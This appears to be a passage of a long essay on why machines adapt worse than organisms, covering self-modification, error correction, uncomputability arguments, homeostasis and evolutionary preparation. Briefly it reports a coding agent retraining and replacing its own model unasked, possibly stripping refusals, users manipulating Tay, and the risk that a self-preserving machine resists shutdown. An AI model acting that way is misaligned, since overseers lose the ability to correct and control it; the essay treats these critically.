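A language model with fixed weights can still use whatever is in its context, the text it reads before it responds. If a payroll agent's instructions include a new tax rule, it can apply the rule at once. It can also write itself a note that the bank rejects files sent after six o'clock, and read the note next month. One advantage of such notes over changed weights is that a person can read, correct or delete them. Another is that adding a note does not make the model forget how to do arithmetic.

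Notes work best for facts and procedures that can be put into words, and are much less useful for physical sensations such as the feel of a slipping plate. In the November humanoid test, the language models could keep notes from practice, but none of them completed the laundry task. Other obstacles may have caused the failures, but writing down what went wrong was evidently not enough. A model also has to find the right note when it needs it, and a mistaken note can mislead it repeatedly.

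LocoFormer uses recent movements as context, much as a language model uses words. This lets it adjust a physical skill, but its memory is short, so a robot that has walked with a locked knee for a year has no more experience to draw on than one that has done so for 18 seconds. A dog in its second year on three legs, by contrast, has had time to get stronger and more skilful.

### Reasons not to let a system change itself

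Tests of a model show how it performs with the weights it had at the time. Suppose a company checks a payroll agent on 10,000 cases in January and then lets it learn from each month's work. By June its weights have changed, and nobody knows how many of those cases it would still get right. If 50 client companies each have a copy that learns separately, there are 50 different models to check. Pan and colleagues therefore propose that engineers requalify a system after every lasting change it makes to itself.

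Copies that learned separately would no longer all share the same weaknesses. But engineers would learn less about the other copies from a fault in one, and they could not correct all of them with a single fix.

A system that learns from its users can also learn from hostile ones. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. That failure was obvious, but a harmful lesson that affects only rare cases could go unnoticed for months, as the defect in Microsoft's gateway servers did. By then engineers would be unable to undo the lesson without losing everything the system had learned since.

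Self-modification can also remove safeguards. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance sometimes retrained and replaced its own model without being told to. Such training could remove refusals the model had learned.

These are reasons to separate learning from use, but not to give up learning. Engineers can collect a system's experience, train a copy on it, test the copy and keep the old version in case the new one does worse. The fixed controllers of walking robots are also easier to test than ones that rewrite themselves, because testers can lock each joint in turn and see whether the robot stays up. The drawback is that if training did not prepare a robot for some kind of damage, the robot may keep falling until its makers release a new version.

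## Arguments that the gap is fundamental

Some writers think that part of the gap between machines and organisms would remain even if engineers retrained a robot every time it fell because of a kind of damage its training had left out. They argue that digital code is too exact, that no program can find a use for something unless its programmers allowed for it, and that a machine has nothing to lose. A fourth argument, that evolution has prepared animals in advance, can support either side, because engineers might be able to give machines similar preparation.

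### Exact code

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that software "breaks before it bends". In the simplest version of this argument, a digital system stores everything as bits, each either right or wrong, and one wrong bit can change everything. For example, if a payroll program stores a salary of $3,000 as a binary number, one flipped bit can turn it into $134,072.

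But computers can find and correct a flipped bit. Suppose an engineer adds three check bits to protect the four data bits 1, 0, 1, 1. The first check bit covers data bits 1, 2 and 4, the second covers 1, 3 and 4, and the third covers 2, 3 and 4. The engineer sets each check bit so that its group, the check bit plus the data bits it covers, contains an even number of 1s. If data bit 3 flips, the second and third groups will have an odd number of 1s and the first will still have an even number. Only data bit 3 belongs to exactly those two groups, so the computer can identify that bit and flip it back. Server memory commonly has eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two.

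However, an error-correcting code only restores what somebody stored, so it will preserve a programmer's wrong instruction. Lanier's later version of the argument is about mistakes of this kind. *The Gory Antigora* (2006), his essay for Cato Unbound, compares changes to software with changes to DNA. A small change in DNA usually alters the body slightly or not at all, so evolution can sort helpful changes from harmful ones. A small change in a program too often makes it crash, and a crash doesn't show what would have worked better.

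DNA is also a discrete code, though, with four letters that a cell reads three at a time. If the C goes missing from THE CAT SAW THE DOG, the sentence becomes THE ATS AWT HED OG, and losing one letter of a gene can ruin a protein in the same way. The programmer Eric Raymond made a similar objection in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), pointing out that a single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects. He argued that people see few such failures because most victims die in the womb.

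Raymond goes too far when he denies that biology is robust. Every child is born with about 60 or 70 single-letter mutations that neither parent had, and most children are healthy. But most of these mutations fall in DNA that does little or nothing, so they resemble changes to code that a program never runs. When Schulte and colleagues changed code that did run, more than a third of the altered programs still passed all their tests. Organisms may well tolerate small changes better than software does, but both can survive some changes and fail after others.

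Neural networks are a clearer counterexample to the idea that a digital system has to be exact throughout. They run on ordinary digital hardware, but few of their numbers have to be exactly right. To save memory, developers often round a language model's weights so that each has 16 possible values instead of 65,536, and the model usually works only a little worse. But in a common number format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 10^38, which can wreck the output. The attacks on image classifiers also showed that a network can tolerate random noise and still fail when somebody chooses the changes to do harm.

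As a remedy for brittleness, Lanier proposed in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me* (2003) that the parts of a program should recognise one another as patterns instead of following a strict protocol. Pattern recognition makes small errors all the time, but a small mismatch doesn't stop it. An AI agent works in much the same way when it finds a button that has moved on a web page.

Lanier was writing about software as people knew how to make it, and he neither showed nor claimed to show that digital systems have to be brittle. In 2000 he left open whether the trouble came from human error or from the nature of software. He also suggested that nature has a software crisis of its own. Germs, for instance, quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

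### Uses that nobody can list

The most ambitious argument is in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), which concludes that no algorithm can do everything an organism can.

One argument begins with the uses of an engine block, which drives a car but can also serve as a paperweight, the chassis of a tractor, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody could list all its uses, and nobody can deduce one use from another. Both points seem right, but they are as true for people as for programs, and a person can find a new use without a complete list.

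Roli and colleagues' next premise is that an algorithm works by deduction from objects, properties and rules that its designers have defined, explicitly or implicitly. It can produce new combinations, as a child can with Lego bricks, but they think it cannot do anything like cutting up the bricks and taping the pieces together.

Whether this is true depends on how much a robot's engineers have to define. Suppose a robot has 30 joints with ten positions each and receives 20 commands a second. In ten seconds it can carry out any of 10^6000 sequences. Its engineers defined the joints and the positions and may never have thought about coconuts. But those sequences include anything the robot could do with an engine block in ten seconds and, if it has a knife, cutting up a Lego brick.

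The difficulty is finding the right sequence of actions. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that discovers, by moving at random, that a block is hard and sharp. They ask how it could know that this matters for opening a coconut, while the fact that the block slides to the left does not. If cracking the nut takes several steps, the robot has no sign that it is getting closer. This is a good objection to random search, but an animal that twitched its muscles at random would fail too. Both need earlier experience to guide the search. That is a practical requirement and has no bearing on whether the process is computable.

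Roli and colleagues argue that machines' ability to learn does not close the gap between them and living things. A learning program, they say, only finds correlations among variables its designers supplied, and improves only by a measure its designers chose.

An experiment from 2002 counts against the first half of this answer. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex let an evolutionary algorithm connect transistors on a circuit board, and scored each circuit on how well it produced a regular oscillation. Some of the successful circuits were radio receivers rather than oscillators. They used the board's printed tracks as aerials and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Nobody had programmed the algorithm with the information that a track could be an aerial or that the computer gave off radio waves, so it had found a use for something that no one had listed. But the second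 half still stands, because Bird and Layzell decided what to score.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that the difficulty arises earlier, in deciding what to pay attention to. They say an algorithm operates in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the problem. An organism lives in a "large world" with no limit to the features it could notice, and has to decide which ones matter before it can solve anything. If a program searched for the relevant features, it would first need another search to decide where to look, and so on without end.

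A regress like this would also stop an organism if nothing ended it. A newborn mammal's inherited senses and reflexes end it, so the animal doesn't have to work out that milk matters. A program can also start with built-in or learned habits of attention. An AI agent looking for a start date in a long contract doesn't consider every possible purpose of every word. Jaeger and colleagues describe the organism's solution as Darwinian, since it tries competing strategies against one another and keeps those that work. Programmers have been writing evolutionary algorithms, which work similarly, for decades. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a program can only mimic the process.

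An online review of their paper, also called *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that they considered only classical computation and that unconventional designs might solve the problem. But according to *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026), all known general models of computation can compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, the simple idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. A different design might be faster, but speed would not help if the process really were uncomputable.

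### Can anyone state the possibilities in advance?

Kauffman distinguishes unpredictable systems from "unprestatable" ones. A die is unpredictable, but anyone can list its six results beforehand. He thinks evolution is unprestatable, because nobody could have listed the functions and ways of life it would produce.

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, states this idea mathematically. A system has a fixed set of detailed states, and a large-scale description sorts them into groups. For example, "hot" and "cold" are two groups of molecular arrangements. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten states in 115,975. If the number of states is finite, someone could in principle list all the possible groupings. A finite system that follows fixed rules must also eventually repeat itself, so someone could watch a full cycle and see which groupings ever become relevant.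 Strictly speaking, such a system is therefore always prestatable, although the list may be far too long for any real computer.

The result is different for a system with no limit on its size. Palessandro constructs one in which every variable that could matter is known in advance, but no procedure can determine, for every variable, whether it ever will. The proof uses Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Palessandro's system carries out a computation in which each variable becomes relevant only if a corresponding program stops.

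So an unbounded algorithm can be unprestatable in this sense, while a finite organism that follows fixed rules cannot, which makes the property a poor way to distinguish organisms from algorithms. Kauffman could still object to describing an organism and its surroundings by a fixed set of detailed states, but he would then need to explain what such a description leaves out.

### A simulated brain

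The argument about unlisted uses should also apply to a simulated brain. Suppose engineers simulate every cell of a person's brain closely enough for the simulation to react as a person would, and connect it to a robot body. The simulation is an algorithm with a fixed list of cell types and rules. If the robot picks up an engine block and cracks a coconut with it, an algorithm has found a new use for the block.

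Roli and colleagues must therefore hold that no such simulation could work fully, and they do conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not computable. But Jaeger and colleagues say their account requires no new forces or laws of physics. These claims are hard to reconcile because, as far as anyone knows, a large enough computer could approximate the known laws as closely as necessary. The simulation might not predict what a particular person would do, because tiny differences grow, but it would only have to behave as some person might.

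Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are more sympathetic to the idea that nature does things no algorithm can, and suggest radioactive decay as a possible example. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that undecidable processes exist in nature, because all proofs of undecidability rely on some kind of infinity. If computers lacked only randomness, engineers could supply it by connecting them to a Geiger counter.

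They also distinguish between being a computer and being something a computer can model. James Watt's governor, which used a pair of spinning weights to keep steam engines at a steady speed, did no calculations, though engineers can calculate what it will do. A brain may also be something a computer can model without being a computer itself, and that may matter for whether a machine could have experiences. It matters less for brittleness, since a robot that only mimics the discovery of a new tool can still use the tool to open a coconut.

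### What would count against the argument?

Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation. They answer that their theory explains more about living things. But this leaves it unclear what a machine would have to do to prove them wrong.

Digital organisms in a simulation called Avida evolved to feed on new nutrients and to live off one another. Roli and colleagues say these changes don't count as discoveries, because the programmers had implicitly made them possible when they set up the simulation. The same reasoning could dismiss any discovery by a machine, and even a crow's new tool, since that could be called implicit in the crow's genes, its brain and the available twigs. The argument is meaningful only if the same standard applies to machines and animals.

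A fair test might have outsiders choose a goal and a pile of objects after engineers finish building the robot. The coconut and the engine block would no longer be suitable, because those examples are probably in language models' training data. If robots kept failing such tests while crows and children passed, that would be evidence that the gap exists, but not that it is permanent. If robots passed, defenders of a fundamental gap would have to give up the claim about behaviour or explain why the crow's success counts and the robot's doesn't.

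Roli and colleagues argued that mathematicians discover proofs through flashes of insight, which are not algorithmic. AI systems have since provided a rough test of this claim. By late 2026, they had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. One could reply that these proofs were already implicit in the axioms, but so is every proof a person has found.

The evidence from artificial life is more favourable to the view that the gap is fundamental. Evolutionary simulations have tended to reach a certain level of complexity and then stop, while life on Earth has kept producing new forms. That view predicts this pattern, but simulated worlds that were too small could also produce it, and so far nobody has run one at anything near the scale of a planet.

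Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system has no history of its own, because its outputs depend entirely on its inputs. A commenter in the forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model's weights and context amount to such a history. That seems right, since an agent that has made notes can respond differently to the same request a month later. But people chose what the model's training would reward, so it is still an open question whose goals the model pursues.

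### Something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving machines an overriding goal of self-preservation. Living things survive through homeostasis, keeping temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within safe limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their hope that a robot able to sense danger to itself would develop something like feelings to guide its behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) makes the stronger claim that only living systems can set their own goals, because only they manufacture themselves.

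One argument for linking brittleness to a lack of stakes is that a living thing can judge any event by its effect on its survival. A cleaning robot whose only measure of success is dust collected might carry on as the room floods. A mouse that has never seen a flood will get wet and cold, and leave. The mouse has a more general criterion, but an animal can know that something is wrong without knowing what to do about it. Having their survival at stake did not stop jewel beetles from trying to mate with beer bottles.

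The next premise is that ordinary machines have no such criterion. This is often true, but engineers have known how to provide one since 1948, when the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed his homeostat. It had four electrical units, each with a magnetic needle whose position affected the other three. The machine's task was to keep all four needles near the middle. If a needle strayed too far, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 random settings, which changed how the unit responded. The switches kept moving until the needles settled. When Ashby reversed a connection or forced two needles to move together, the homeostat usually found settings that worked again.

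The homeostat monitored its own condition and changed itself when that condition got worse, which is the feature Man and Damasio admire. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that some theories of life resemble Ashby's design, except that in them a living system keeps its own organisation steady. But the homeostat was not alive, and nothing bad would have happened to it if a needle had stayed at the edge. It needed only a quantity to keep within limits and a way to try something else.

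Ashby recognised that the homeostat's method, trying random settings until it becomes stable, doesn't scale well. The homeostat had 25^4, or 390,625, combinations of settings, and enough of them were stable for it to find one by chance. If a machine has 20 parts with two settings each, and only one combination works, trying a random combination every second will take about 12 days on average. If the machine can detect when each part is right and leave that part alone, setting them one after another will take about 40 seconds. Adaptation is therefore much easier when a system's parts can recover separately, whether or not the system has anything at stake.

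One could argue that real danger makes a system adapt better than an artificial target does. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a version of this idea with a neural network whose classifications affected its own computing machinery. They then changed which labels went with which data, as if all the cats had become dogs. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

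This result is encouraging for Man and Damasio's proposal, but the vulnerable system was a program, which counts against the idea that only living things can benefit from vulnerability. A system may not need to be vulnerable to adapt. The damaged six-legged robot searched for a new gait when its speed dropped, even though it would have been no worse off if the search had failed.

A machine that cares about its own survival could be a nuisance or a danger, because it might avoid risky work or resist being switched off. Roli and colleagues warn that an AI able to choose its own goals might be beyond human control, which would defeat the purpose of building it. Engineers can get much of the benefit by having a robot track narrower measures, such as its battery level, temperature and balance, and letting a person overrule it.

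### A head start from evolution

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals depend less on learning than AI researchers tend to assume. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without being taught. Natural selection has shaped their brains, so they need to learn much less in their lifetimes. Moravec explained his paradox in a similar way.

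The human genome is too small to contain a complete wiring diagram of the brain. A human brain has about 10^11 nerve cells, each with at least 1,000 connections, or 10^14 in all. Identifying the cell that a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome has three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits, so the list is about 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain, and suggests that this "genomic bottleneck" may favour rules that work in many situations.

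Artificial neural networks begin with random weights, so, the argument continues, comparing their training with an animal's lifetime of learning is unfair. Their training has to do what both evolution and learning do for an animal. This was a good correction to claims that networks need absurdly many examples, but it is less true now that many robot policies start from networks already trained on huge collections of images and text. These policies, however, inherit all of the earlier network's weights, with no equivalent of the bottleneck.

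If the gap comes from missing experience, engineers can close it by supplying that experience. The cost depends on what experience is needed. A person has been awake for about 117,000 hours by age 20. Recording that many hours of robot activity, with an operator paid $30 an hour, would cost $3.5 million, which a large company could easily afford.

Repeating evolution in simulation would be impractical. By a common estimate, about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and insects have existed for about 400 million years, which gives 4 × 10^27 insect-years. A million simulated robots running a thousand times faster than real life would take 4 × 10^18 years to match that, about 300 million times the age of the universe.

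Engineers don't have to repeat evolution. Natural selection is very inefficient because it acts only on how many descendants an animal leaves. Training can use every mistake to adjust every weight, and a robot can learn from human demonstrations without having evolved itself. Liu and colleagues trained their walking controller on many simulated bodies, which took a lot of computing but was practical, and the robot could then cope with a body it had not trained on.

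Robots learning to handle objects are limited more by the kind of experience they get than by the amount. Simulators don't reproduce wet plates and tangled laundry well, and Brooks is right that nobody has a good way to record touch. More experience also lets a machine handle more situations, but not every situation. Zador's argument gives good reason to expect the gap to shrink, but neither machines nor animals are guaranteed to cope with conditions that nothing has prepared them for.

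### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The preparation a system needs depends partly on how many different responses it must have. Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), sets a lower limit on that number.

Imagine a dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, that should stay at 0. Something turns it by anywhere from zero to five steps, and a regulator may then turn it further. If the regulator can also turn it by zero to five steps, it can always bring the dial back to 0. If it can only leave the dial alone or turn it by three steps, it can correct a disturbance of zero or three. A disturbance of one leaves the dial at 1 or 4, and a disturbance of two leaves it at 2 or 5. Whatever the regulator does, the dial will end up in at least three different positions over the six disturbances. In general,

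number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The formula assumes that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The regulator also has to detect how far the dial has moved, because without that information six responses are no better than one.

The law applies to bacteria, dogs and payroll programs alike, so it does not by itself imply that machines must be more brittle than organisms. It also does not require anyone to list the responses beforehand. A large number of responses is relatively easy to get by combining a small number of parts. A robot with ten basic movements can make a million different sequences of six, and the immune system makes millions of different antibodies from a few hundred gene segments.

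One response sometimes works for many disturbances. A soft gripper closes around a cup, a lemon or a toy with the same command, and a restart clears many kinds of temporary fault. The formula's assumption does not hold in these cases, because the same response to different disturbances leads to the same good outcome. Designers can save a lot of preparation by looking for responses that don't depend on the details. The law does limit a program whose problems need different solutions. With only one response to bad records, such as halting, it cannot correct them all.

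### Principle, method and cost

Only the argument about unlisted uses implies that no digital machine could ever close the gap, and its supporters are still developing it. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, apply the distinction between unpredictable and unprestatable to language models. They accept that people find the models' work surprising and that there are limits to how well anyone can predict it, but add that creativity can also be transformative and inventive. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands call for serious study of the possibility that life and cognition go beyond algorithms. Palessandro's result, however, makes it harder to base the argument on unprestatability. Hornischer's theorem about digit classifiers doesn't support the argument either, since it seems to apply to animals too. Defenders would need to find a physical process in living things that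 no computer could approximate, and nobody has identified one.

The other arguments are better read as criticisms of present methods. Lanier described the software of his time, and neural networks have since removed much of the exactness he objected to, though they have their own weaknesses. Man and Damasio propose a new design, which would make little sense if machines could never benefit from it. Zador describes what machines have not yet been given. Work from 2025 supports both sides of this narrower dispute about present methods. Brooks explains why robots still lack the sense of touch they need, while Liu and colleagues show a robot that adapted to bodies outside its training.

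Raymond thought that much of what Lanier wanted was already possible, but that customers did not want it enough to pay for it. He was writing about ambiguity in software, but a similar explanation fits some of the failures in this field better than a fundamental limit does. Cloudflare's engineers could make a program keep its last good file without a new theory of life. Evolutionary preparation is also partly a matter of cost, because a company will pay to train a robot for the broken joints it expects but may not pay to train it for damage that might never happen.
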